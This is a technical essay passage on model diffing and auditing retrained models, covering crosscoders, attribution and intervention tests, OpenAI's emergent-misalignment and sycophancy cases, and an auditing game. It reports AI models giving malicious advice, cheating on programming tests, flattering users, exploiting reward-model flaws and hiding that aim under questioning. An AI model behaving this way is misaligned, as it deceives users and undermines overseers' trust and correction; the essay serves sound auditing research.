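A worked example shows one way this happens. Suppose a feature contributes 10 units to the new model's activations and 3 units to the old model's, and λ is 6. If the crosscoder represents p of the old model's 3 units, the error is (3 − p)² and the penalty is 6p. Leaving the feature out gives a total of 9, while representing one unit gives 4 + 6 = 10. The total is lowest at p = 0, so training shrinks the feature's direction for the old model to zero. The same calculation for the new model gives 7 units. The relative decoder norm is then 7 / (0 + 7)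 = 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the new model, although the old model had it at 30% of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In this simple case, it removes any contribution of λ/2 or less.

The other error, latent decoupling, can split a concept that both models represent equally well into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with a length of 3 in each model adds a penalty of 6λ when its activity is 1. Two separate features, each with a length of 3 in one model and 0 in the other, add the same total, 3λ + 3λ. Since the loss is no lower for the shared version, training may produce the split one, and the assessor then sees one feature that seems to have appeared and another that seems to have vanished. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1, meaning that the "new" and "lost" directions were identical.

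Their check for both errors, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a supposedly new feature is present in the old model. For a set of activations y, a program finds the multiplier β that brings βfᵢdᵢ,new closest to y over many texts:

β = Σ fᵢ(dᵢ,new · y) / (‖dᵢ,new‖² Σ fᵢ²)

It does this separately for the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to explain and the part it did explain. In each case it divides the old model's β by the new model's. A high ratio in the unexplained part reveals shrinkage, because the feature was in the old model and the crosscoder left it out. A high ratio in the explained part reveals decoupling, because other features have reproduced it. (For the new model, the program treats the feature's own contribution as unexplained, so that there is something to compare with.)

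In the worked example, the ratio for the unexplained part is 3/10, or 0.3. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the chat model only if that ratio is below 0.2 and the ratio for the explained part is below 0.5, so they would reject this one. They found the same errors in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained and in models from the Llama 3 family.

The remedy is to replace the penalty with a quota. A BatchTopK crosscoder processes n inputs together, ranks all the activities, each weighted by the combined length of its feature's two directions, then keeps the n × k highest and sets the rest to zero. An average of k features are therefore active per input, and this study used k = 100. Without a penalty on length, nothing in training favours deleting the old model's 3 units. Splitting a concept into two features also becomes wasteful, because they take up two places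 in the quota.

This worked well on Gemma. The ratios for the unexplained part fell almost to zero, and most of the features labelled chat-only passed both tests. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder, and the BatchTopK version had more genuine ones at every threshold they tried. Later work such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which fits one list to several models at once, uses BatchTopK for this reason. An assessor who receives a crosscoder report should therefore ask which version produced it and, if it was L1, ask for Latent Scaling results.

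### What chat training added to Gemma

The surviving features are specific enough to be useful. One had an activity of about 76 on a question about how to build a bomb but was inactive on a remark about disliking French people. Another was inactive on the bomb question but reached about 48 on a remark similar to the one about French people. Both features concern refusal, so an assessor who tested only requests for weapons would learn little about how the model handles stereotypes. Minder and colleagues also found features for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own experiences and feelings.

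Of the new features, 40 per cent were active mostly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer, and 67 per cent had at least a third of their activity there. Ordinary web text has no such markers, so an assessor who compares the models only on that text could miss much of what chat training changed.

To test how much of the change the list captured, Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the next-token probabilities still were from the chat model's. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features closed 50 per cent of the gap, while the less specific half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by length didn't pick out the important ones at all.

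The full list of features closed 78 per cent of the gap over those early tokens but only 59 per cent over whole answers, where the part of the activations that neither crosscoder could explain did slightly better. Much of what makes the chat model different is therefore missing from the list, even with the better method and a small model.

### Changes that shared features crowd out

BatchTopK corrects the false positives but leaves a bias against exclusive features. A shared feature takes up one entry on the list and reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive feature takes up the same space and reduces it in only one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that an exclusive feature therefore has to be active more often to be included. In an artificial test described in the survey, this difference in frequency appeared with 700 known features and room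 for 1,024 on the list, but disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 entries. A real model probably has far more features than any list can hold, so a crosscoder may leave out a new behaviour that appears only rarely.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder addresses this by dividing the list into one section for shared features and one for each model's exclusive features. It fixes an exclusive feature's direction in the other model at zero, so the feature no longer has to help with both models. In an artificial test with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive, this version found more of the exclusive features than two rival designs did, especially when the list was too short to hold every feature. It also generally mislabelled more shared features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse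 than raising a false alarm.

To use the method on models with different architectures, the researchers first had to match up the two models' tokens. In a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the method found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and pro-government statements about China, and a Llama feature for assertions of American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder found only a version of the Qwen feature that was less exclusive to Qwen. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the Qwen feature turned up again in all five runs and the Llama feature in four.

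The "exclusive" label on a reserved entry is not, by itself, evidence that the models differ. In an ordinary crosscoder, a relative decoder norm near 1 results from training, though it isn't always trustworthy. In the dedicated version, the developers of the crosscoder decide beforehand how many features will be exclusive, so several thousand entries carry that label whatever the models are like. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked the label separately. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to carry each feature across, and asked a language model whether the feature had the same effect there.

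The reserved section also has no obvious right size. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 48 crosscoders that differ in the length of the list, the quota, the size of the reserved section and other settings. Researchers studying a known behaviour can pick the crosscoder that isolates it best, but an assessor looking for an unknown change can't choose this way.

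### Narrow changes

Fine-tuning on one small subject makes the crowding worse, because the new features are active on few texts and contribute little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that depends only on the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(a_new − a_old) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ,new − dᵢ,old)‖²

The sum leaves out the shared features, which make up a fifth of the list, so the remaining features have to account for the change. Kassem and colleagues also have both models answer the same ordinary prompts and add the answers to the training text, because the effects of fine-tuning show more clearly in text that a model writes itself.

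They tried the method on ten models with planted behaviours, of the same kinds used to test the Activation Difference Lens, such as models with false beliefs about cakes. In each model they looked at the three features with the highest relative decoder norms, and in all ten at least one of these controlled the planted behaviour. An earlier design that reserves entries for shared features succeeded on six models, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with a quota of 200 succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers).

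The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0 per cent, but that figure counts models in which the method found no useful feature, which would be misses rather than false alarms. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three features had any effect on behaviour, so an assessor would still have to rule out the others. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama, and every relative norm was between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because there was no difference for the new term to act on. A comparison with control models retrained on ordinary data would be a better test.

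A simpler alternative is to subtract the old activations from the new ones and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. Anything both models represent identically cancels out before training starts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this approach with a crosscoder on a small model that has 960 activations per layer, so the autoencoder takes 960 inputs and the crosscoder takes 1,920. But the difference alone doesn't show whether retraining introduced a concept or strengthened an existing one, so the assessor has to check the old model.

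### When two versions are close relatives

Most of these studies compare models that differ greatly or in one planted respect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) examines a case closer to an ordinary update. It compares the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a variant trained further with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. On a website where people vote between models' answers, the variant's rating was 20 points higher overall. In mathematics it was 10 points higher, but 12 points lower after an adjustment for style.

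A BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 entries found no feature that belonged to only one of the two versions, even though people could tell the versions apart. Boughorbel and colleagues think that SimPO mostly adjusts preferences and style without creating new representations. The bias towards shared features could also have contributed to the result.

They then compared each version with the model from before chat training. After Latent Scaling, 92 features were specific to the SimPO variant and 113 to the ordinary chat version. A language model sorted these features into categories. The paper reports that safety features increased by 32.8 per cent and instruction-following features by 151.7 per cent, while features for managing hallucinations fell by 68.5 per cent.

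These percentages are much less reliable than they look. The share of safety features rose from 16.07 to 21.35 per cent, which is what 18 features out of 112 and 19 out of 89 would give. If those are the counts, the increase is one extra feature on a shorter list. The figure for instruction-following fits a doubling, which could be from one feature to two. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish that the features caused any difference in performance. Counting features is also a poor way to measure a change, because one feature may matter more than 50 others.

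### Lists that depend on the seed

The two counts also came from separately trained crosscoders, and feature lists from separate training runs differ even when the model is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating such a list as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete inventory of what the model uses.

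Paulo and Belrose also found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with a TopK quota, a close relative of BatchTopK. Using BatchTopK to avoid features that wrongly appear new may therefore make the feature lists less repeatable. They didn't study crosscoders, so this is an unconfirmed risk for an assessor to check.

How much the instability matters depends on which features are unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reproduce the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text and contribute little. Although the individual features vary, they tend to lie in the same region of the activation space each time. The instability is therefore a minor problem for a general description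 of a model, but it matters more to an assessor looking for a planted trigger, because a trigger is also a rare detail of the text and would contribute little on average.

An assessor can detect the problem by training the crosscoder again with several seeds and checking which findings return, as Anthropic did with the Chinese and American features. A short list of features also helps. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a study of reasoning models, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a list of only 15 features five times, and on average 93 per cent of the features matched between runs. But a list that short can describe only very broad differences. A finding that appears in one run out of five may still be real, so an assessor can test it directly on both models instead of discarding it.

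### Features that turned or moved

Retraining may also rotate a feature's direction without changing what the feature does. If fine-tuning rotated every direction in a layer by 60 degrees and the later layers adjusted to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Yet every feature would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its old direction, below the 0.7 threshold in stage-wise diffing. Bricken and colleagues describe such drift as a limitation of their method. One sign of it is that features unrelated to the training also rotate. In their experiments, a few such features appeared repeatedly, even when they swapped in the ordinary model.

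A crosscoder handles a simple rotation of a feature better, because it gives each feature a separate direction in each model. The rotated feature is still listed as shared, and its two decoder directions have similar norms but a wide angle between them. An assessor who checks only the relative norms will miss the rotation. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore also uses the angle to sort shared features into those that training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected.

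A harder case arises when the new model uses an old concept on different texts, because a crosscoder matches features by when they are active. Suppose the old model represented danger only when reading about weapons, and the new one also does so when reading about insults. The crosscoder may then list danger in insults as a feature of the new model alone. Minder and colleagues say that crosscoders cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that is now active on different texts, and they leave the problem open.

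Experiments by Kassem and colleagues suggest that this is common. When they added the feature for false cake facts to the old model's activations, the old model began to agree that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. The same thing happened with harmful advice. The old models could evidently already respond to these features, even though the crosscoder had ranked them among the most specific to the new models. It is therefore safest to read "exclusive to the new model" as "more active in the new model on the texts we used". That may be all an assessor needs for a requirement about behaviour, but it isn't enough to support a claim that the old model lacked the ability.

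### Changes that are not single features

All these methods assume that a change consists of directions that become stronger, weaker or active at different times. But some concepts, such as a position in a repeating cycle, may need several numbers. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tries a crosscoder that gives each feature a block of several numbers instead of one. In an artificial test with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, training often put one exclusive feature from each model into the same block. Because both models use that block, it looks shared, and two real differences are missing from the results.

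A change may also lie in the order and timing of things the old model could already do. Venhoff and colleagues studied this in nine reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Instead of listing differences, they tried to rebuild each reasoning model from its base model:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features served as categories of reasoning, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try something else.
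2. For each category, they trained a direction that makes the base model reason in that way.
3. They let the base model write. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, its activations determined the category, and the program added the matching direction to the base model's activations.

The result is a hybrid, and its score measures how much of the change the description covers. If the base model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems, the reasoning model 80 per cent and the hybrid 70 per cent, the hybrid recovers three-quarters of the gap.

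For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap on average across three sets of mathematics problems, although the program intervened on only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has. A crosscoder could list all of these as shared features and find no new ones, even though the model had become far better at mathematics.

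The hybrid doesn't fully explain the timing, because it relies on the reasoning model whenever the two disagree. It locates the change in the choice of moment but doesn't identify the rule behind that choice. Venhoff and colleagues also trained three sets of directions for each model and kept the best, though they chose it using problems separate from the final tests.

For four distilled models, which had learned from another model's written reasoning, the average recovery was only 11 per cent. The two smallest recovered essentially nothing, and the larger ones reached about 15 to 20 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation creates new ways of reasoning. They argue that the directions must be at fault, because the categories were about as clear for these models as for the others. Their conclusion is plausible, but failing to find a suitable direction in the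 base model doesn't prove that none exists. The 11 per cent figure is useful to an assessor even without an agreed explanation, because it indicates that the description has missed most of the change.

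## Tracing a difference to its cause

An assessor can look for the cause of a new behaviour inside the network or in its training. A developer who knows only the internal cause may be able to suppress the behaviour in the current model, but can't stop it from returning in the next model the company trains. Testing an internal cause takes little computation, while testing a cause in the training requires training the model again.

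### Testing an internal cause

Suppose the retailer's old ranking tool rejects 25 per cent of applicants with gaps in their employment, and the retrained one rejects 40 per cent. A crosscoder has turned up a feature for such gaps that is more active in the new model. An assessor with both models can intervene in several ways:

1. She can put the old model's activations into the new one, which researchers call patching. Both models read the same application. At one layer, a program replaces the new model's activations with the old model's and lets the new model finish its calculation.
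2. She can remove the feature from the new model. The program subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along the feature's direction, which leaves h − (h·d)d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1.
3. She can steer the old model with the feature, which gives h + s·d, where s is the strength.

If the feature is responsible, rejections should fall after patching or removal and rise after steering. Patching a whole layer swaps everything in it, so to test one feature the assessor swaps only the part along d. If this lowers the rejection rate from 40 to 28 per cent, the patch has undone (40 − 28) / (40 − 25), or 80 per cent, of the change. The same tests work on the hospital's classifier, with scans in place of applications.

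Interfering with a network can also change its behaviour by damaging it. The assessor should therefore repeat each test with random directions of the same size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as mandatory. If random directions bring rejections down to 30 per cent, the feature explains very little.

### How narrow training made a model broadly malicious

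The best-known use of these tests is OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had discovered in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with deliberate security holes. They called this emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team looked for its cause.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. For every question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. A ninth set contained 6,000 programming requests with secure or insecure code. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these datasets and gave each copy 44 test prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, counting an answer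 as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Every dataset of wrong answers or insecure code made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct datasets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The correct and incorrect versions used the same questions, so this comparison already traces the misalignment to the answers.

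To find the internal cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The search went as follows:

1. They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
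3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten strongest features.
4. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten, and misalignment fell.

The feature that worked best ranked tenth by increase in activity. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of its safety rules) that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Several of the other features in the final ten concern sarcasm. None of the nine features whose activity had risen more made the final ten, so an assessor who relied on the size of the change alone would have examined the wrong features first.

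The team also found a reason training would strengthen this feature. Steering the original model with the feature lowered the loss on every dataset of bad advice and raised it on almost all the good ones. Playing a toxic character makes bad advice easier to predict, but the model also takes on the character's other habits. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which became misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is only a number, the model can't have copied the malice from the wording of its training examples.

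### What a successful intervention leaves open

These interventions show that the toxic persona feature influences misalignment, but not that it is the whole mechanism. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Wang and colleagues say it is still unclear how fine-tuning activates the feature.

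Percentages from interventions are also easy to misread as shares of a whole. Suppose a behaviour occurs only when two features, A and B, are both active. Removing either one stops it, so each appears to account for 100 per cent of the behaviour. If either feature alone is enough, removing one changes nothing, and an assessor may wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. She can catch this mistake by removing both together, but with hundreds of candidate features she can't test every combination.

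Another problem is that steering a model strongly along a direction may produce activations that never occur when it runs normally. The OpenAI team chose the highest strength that left the answers mostly coherent, which is a good way to find out what a feature can do. An assessor should also steer the old model by the amount that retraining added, to find out what the feature does in the retrained model.

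Two models can show the same symptom for different reasons. Some copies of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written material also gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned. But the toxic persona was not very active in these copies, their answers were often incoherent, and error-free material had nearly the same effect as faulty material. The team concluded that this was probably a separate phenomenon.

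Repairing a model doesn't necessarily show what caused the fault. Fine-tuning the model damaged by insecure code on secure code lowered its misalignment score from about 15 per cent to 0.1 per cent in 35 steps of four examples each. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, though 35 × 4 is 140.) Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, though health advice had nothing to do with the fault. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

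Later work supports the main finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four models whose weights are public. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them almost back to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists. This addresses the objection that researchers in such studies pick out the features by looking at a model that is already misaligned, so the features might only describe the result.

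*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different personas apart instead of only moving it towards a bad one. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning on the harmful data while training the model to preserve its old answers in each persona. If the assistant still turns malicious, the damage isn't necessary for that change. The test has no results yet, so the question remains open.

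### Estimating the effect of a training example

A developer who knows which feature controls a behaviour still has to work out which training data to remove. Data attribution aims to identify that data. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines a training example's influence as how much a chosen behaviour changes when the example gets more or less weight in training. The behaviour has to be expressed as a number that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so the assessor might use the probability of a particular malicious answer instead of a grader's yes-or-no verdict.

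The direct way to measure influence is to retrain the model without the example. For 6,000 examples that takes 6,000 retrainings, so researchers estimate the effect instead. An influence function, a tool that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, does this from the finished model:

change in φ from removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here φ is the behaviour, n is the number of training examples, ∇L(z) is the sensitivity of example z's loss to each weight, and ∇φ is the sensitivity of the behaviour to each weight. H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights, and so how tightly the rest of the data constrain them.

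Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its prediction, and training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with squared error (halved, to keep the arithmetic simple) has set it to their average, 4. The example 10 has a sensitivity of 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the weight by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would actually give 2, the average of the other three numbers. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula calculates the effect of counting the 10 slightly less in training and assumes that this effect grows in proportion until the 10 is removed.

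The errors are harder to control in a large model. H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

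A high score can also be misleading about why an example matters. When the ranking tool rejects people with employment gaps, the highest-scoring training examples may be applications that share a form or writing style with the test case but mention no gaps. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), earlier evaluations on pre-training data didn't explicitly check whether the highest-scoring examples had the relevant property. Its own experiments start with data that have a known property and compare a model trained with them to one trained without them, to confirm that the model learned the property from those data.

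It isn't clear that influence-type methods beat an ordinary text search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting results, with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, doing better than these methods on some tests and worse on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. An assessor should therefore ask a developer which methods it tried, and treat the top-ranked training examples as candidates for further testing.

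The same caution applies to Vetter and colleagues' attempt to trace their persona features back to pre-training. They scored a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency among the highest-scoring ones. This fits the idea that models learn bad characters from fiction and other human writing. To show that the stories are the cause, someone would have to pre-train a model without them.

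A newer method, *MAGIC* (2025) by Ilyas and Engstrom, gets much closer to the true effect. It works through the entire training run to calculate exactly how the final behaviour responds to each example's weight, without approximating H. It still extrapolates linearly from there to predict the effect of removing examples, but the paper reports near-exact predictions by the field's usual measures. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one calculation covers every possible set of removals for a given test question and takes compute comparable to the training itself. An assessor needs the full data and the training procedure to use the method, which in practice limits it to people who work at the company or have its cooperation.

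### Learning the effect from many retrainings

Datamodels take a more laborious route and need no calculus. A researcher trains many models, each on a random half of the data, and records how each one handles a particular test case. If the models that saw a certain photograph are on average 2 points more confident about the test case than those that didn't, the photograph gets a weight of about 2. A regression finds all the weights together:

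f(x, S) ≈ θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ

where f is the result on test case x after training on the subset S, and sᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. The method treats the model as a closed box, so it also works for decision trees and other systems without internal features.

In *ModelDiff*, an early attempt to trace differences between models to their causes, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) used datamodels to compare two training methods. For each test image, they removed what the two methods' datamodel weights had in common. They then looked for patterns in what was left, picked out the test images that best fitted each pattern, and guessed what feature those images shared. They checked the guess by editing that feature into other images.

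In one paper's comparison, models trained on randomly cropped and flipped photographs relied on spider webs to recognise spiders. Overlaying a web on arbitrary images raised these models' average confidence in "spider" by 11 to 15 percentage points (the paper gives several figures), compared with 1 point for models trained without cropping or flipping. Cropping and flipping had also raised overall accuracy from 81 to 89 per cent, so an accuracy test would have shown only the improvement.

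Another comparison was between models trained from scratch to tell land birds from water birds and models pre-trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned for the same task. The models trained from scratch had learned to associate yellow with land birds. A yellow patch raised their confidence in "landbird" by 12 points but lowered the pre-trained models' confidence. A human face in the background raised the pre-trained models' confidence in "landbird" by up to 4 points, a quirk the models trained from scratch did not have.

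ModelDiff took a great deal of computation. Shah and colleagues trained 50,000 to 120,000 small image classifiers for each training method, though they got similar results with a tenth as many. ModelDiff also requires both methods to use the same training examples, so it suits an assessor who wants to know what a new training procedure did, but not one whose developer added a year of new applications to the training data. The last step is still useful to any assessor. Pasting a spider web onto a few hundred images and comparing two finished models takes almost no computation.

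### Leaving one ingredient out

When a developer suspects that a batch of data, a reward signal or a setting caused a behaviour, the decisive test is to repeat the retraining without it and see whether the behaviour still appears. Everything else should stay the same, including the amount of training, so the developer should replace a suspect batch with an equal number of ordinary examples.

Because results vary randomly between training runs, detecting the effect of a small ingredient this way takes many retrainings. Suppose the ranking tool's rejection rate for people with employment gaps typically varies by about 2 percentage points from one seed to the next. If leaving out a batch lowers the rate by 5 points, four retrainings with the batch and four without have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If leaving out one application lowers the rate by a tenth of a point, the developer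 would need about 6,300 retrainings with the application and 6,300 without for the same chance.

Published experiments give a sense of how much computation retraining takes. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of just 50 training examples on a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check attributions by retraining, equivalent to running one graphics processor for about eight months.

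Fine-tuning usually takes much less computation to repeat, because the developer can start from the old model and redo only the last stage. OpenAI's team repeated it with different mixtures of good and bad data, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was bad, but with code it appeared only when three-quarters was bad. A developer who removed half the insecure code from a dataset could therefore see the misalignment disappear and wrongly conclude that the removed half had caused it.

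### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, and the model changed in a way OpenAI hadn't wanted. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

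OpenAI published two explanations within days. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, names one cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes a combination of changes, including some to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy.

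| Suspected cause | How firmly OpenAI named it in the second account |
|---|---|
| New reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | "Likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers |
| Weaker influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | OpenAI "believes" the changes together had this effect |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Made sycophancy worse in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |
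| Fresher data | One of the changes that "may have played a part", with no further explanation |

Restoring the old model is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, but it can't show which part did. Neither account describes a retraining with one of the changes left out, so the causes in the table are guesses by people who knew the training well. OpenAI had tested each change separately before combining them, which would miss an effect that needs two changes at once. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, including none and all, and many of OpenAI's updates contain more than three.

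Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small number of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its guidelines for the model discouraged it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

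OpenAI named a more specific cause in 2026, when its models kept mentioning goblins. The habit was concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. A reward meant for good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

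OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company responded by withdrawing the personality, removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even without the personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool telling the model not to mention them. Sycophancy is harder to count and trace because no odd word marks it.

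### Would model diffing have caught it?

Some model-diffing researchers have suggested that the technique might have caught the sycophantic update before release. The emergent-misalignment study gives this idea some support. The toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That version showed no misalignment on the main test but did worse on separate tests of deception.

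The method doesn't depend entirely on prompts written to bring out the fault. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd, out of 2.1 million. A person could read through the top 100 features in an afternoon. If a feature for flattery had ranked near the top for the April update, someone might have asked about it.

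But the April update was a much harder case. Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour they were looking for, and their models had gone through a short round of fine-tuning on one narrow subject. They say this made their task relatively easy. OpenAI's updates combine many adjustments and are meant to change the model's personality. Features for warmth or agreement might well become more active in a good update, so a reviewer would have to judge how much was too much. Researchers who tried the same kind of search on a small Gemma model, comparing it before and after all its chat training, couldn't interpret the features they found.

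Comparing the two versions' behaviour would have been simpler. OpenAI could have given both the same few hundred conversations in which a user is wrong, angry or about to do something rash, and counted how often each version went along with the user. After the rollback, the company said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The most plausible version of the claim is that model diffing might have prompted somebody to write such a test earlier. A suspicious feature alone would have been one more qualitative warning to weigh against good scores, and OpenAI already had such a warning from its expert testers.

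## How often the change is found, and what the search costs

Nobody searched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release, so we can only guess how likely a search was to succeed. Auditing games give firmer evidence. In these tests, organisers plant a behaviour in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers know what they planted, so they can count how often investigators find it.

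### One model with 52 planted beliefs

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published a well-known game of this kind in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Four teams investigated a language model with a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws. The Llama model with 52 planted beliefs, on which researchers later tried Diff Mining and introspection adapters, is a public copy of it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

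1. The model trained on artificial documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models.
2. It then practised exploiting the biases. Marks's team used example answers and reinforcement learning. For the copy, Sheshadri's team used pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the one that exploited more biases.
3. Finally, it trained to withhold the aim under hostile questioning.

Concealment fits the aim, because one of the 52 beliefs is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such flaws. Sheshadri's team left five other biases out of the second stage, and the copy exploited those too. It had apparently learned something more general than a list of habits, although the first-stage documents had described all 52.

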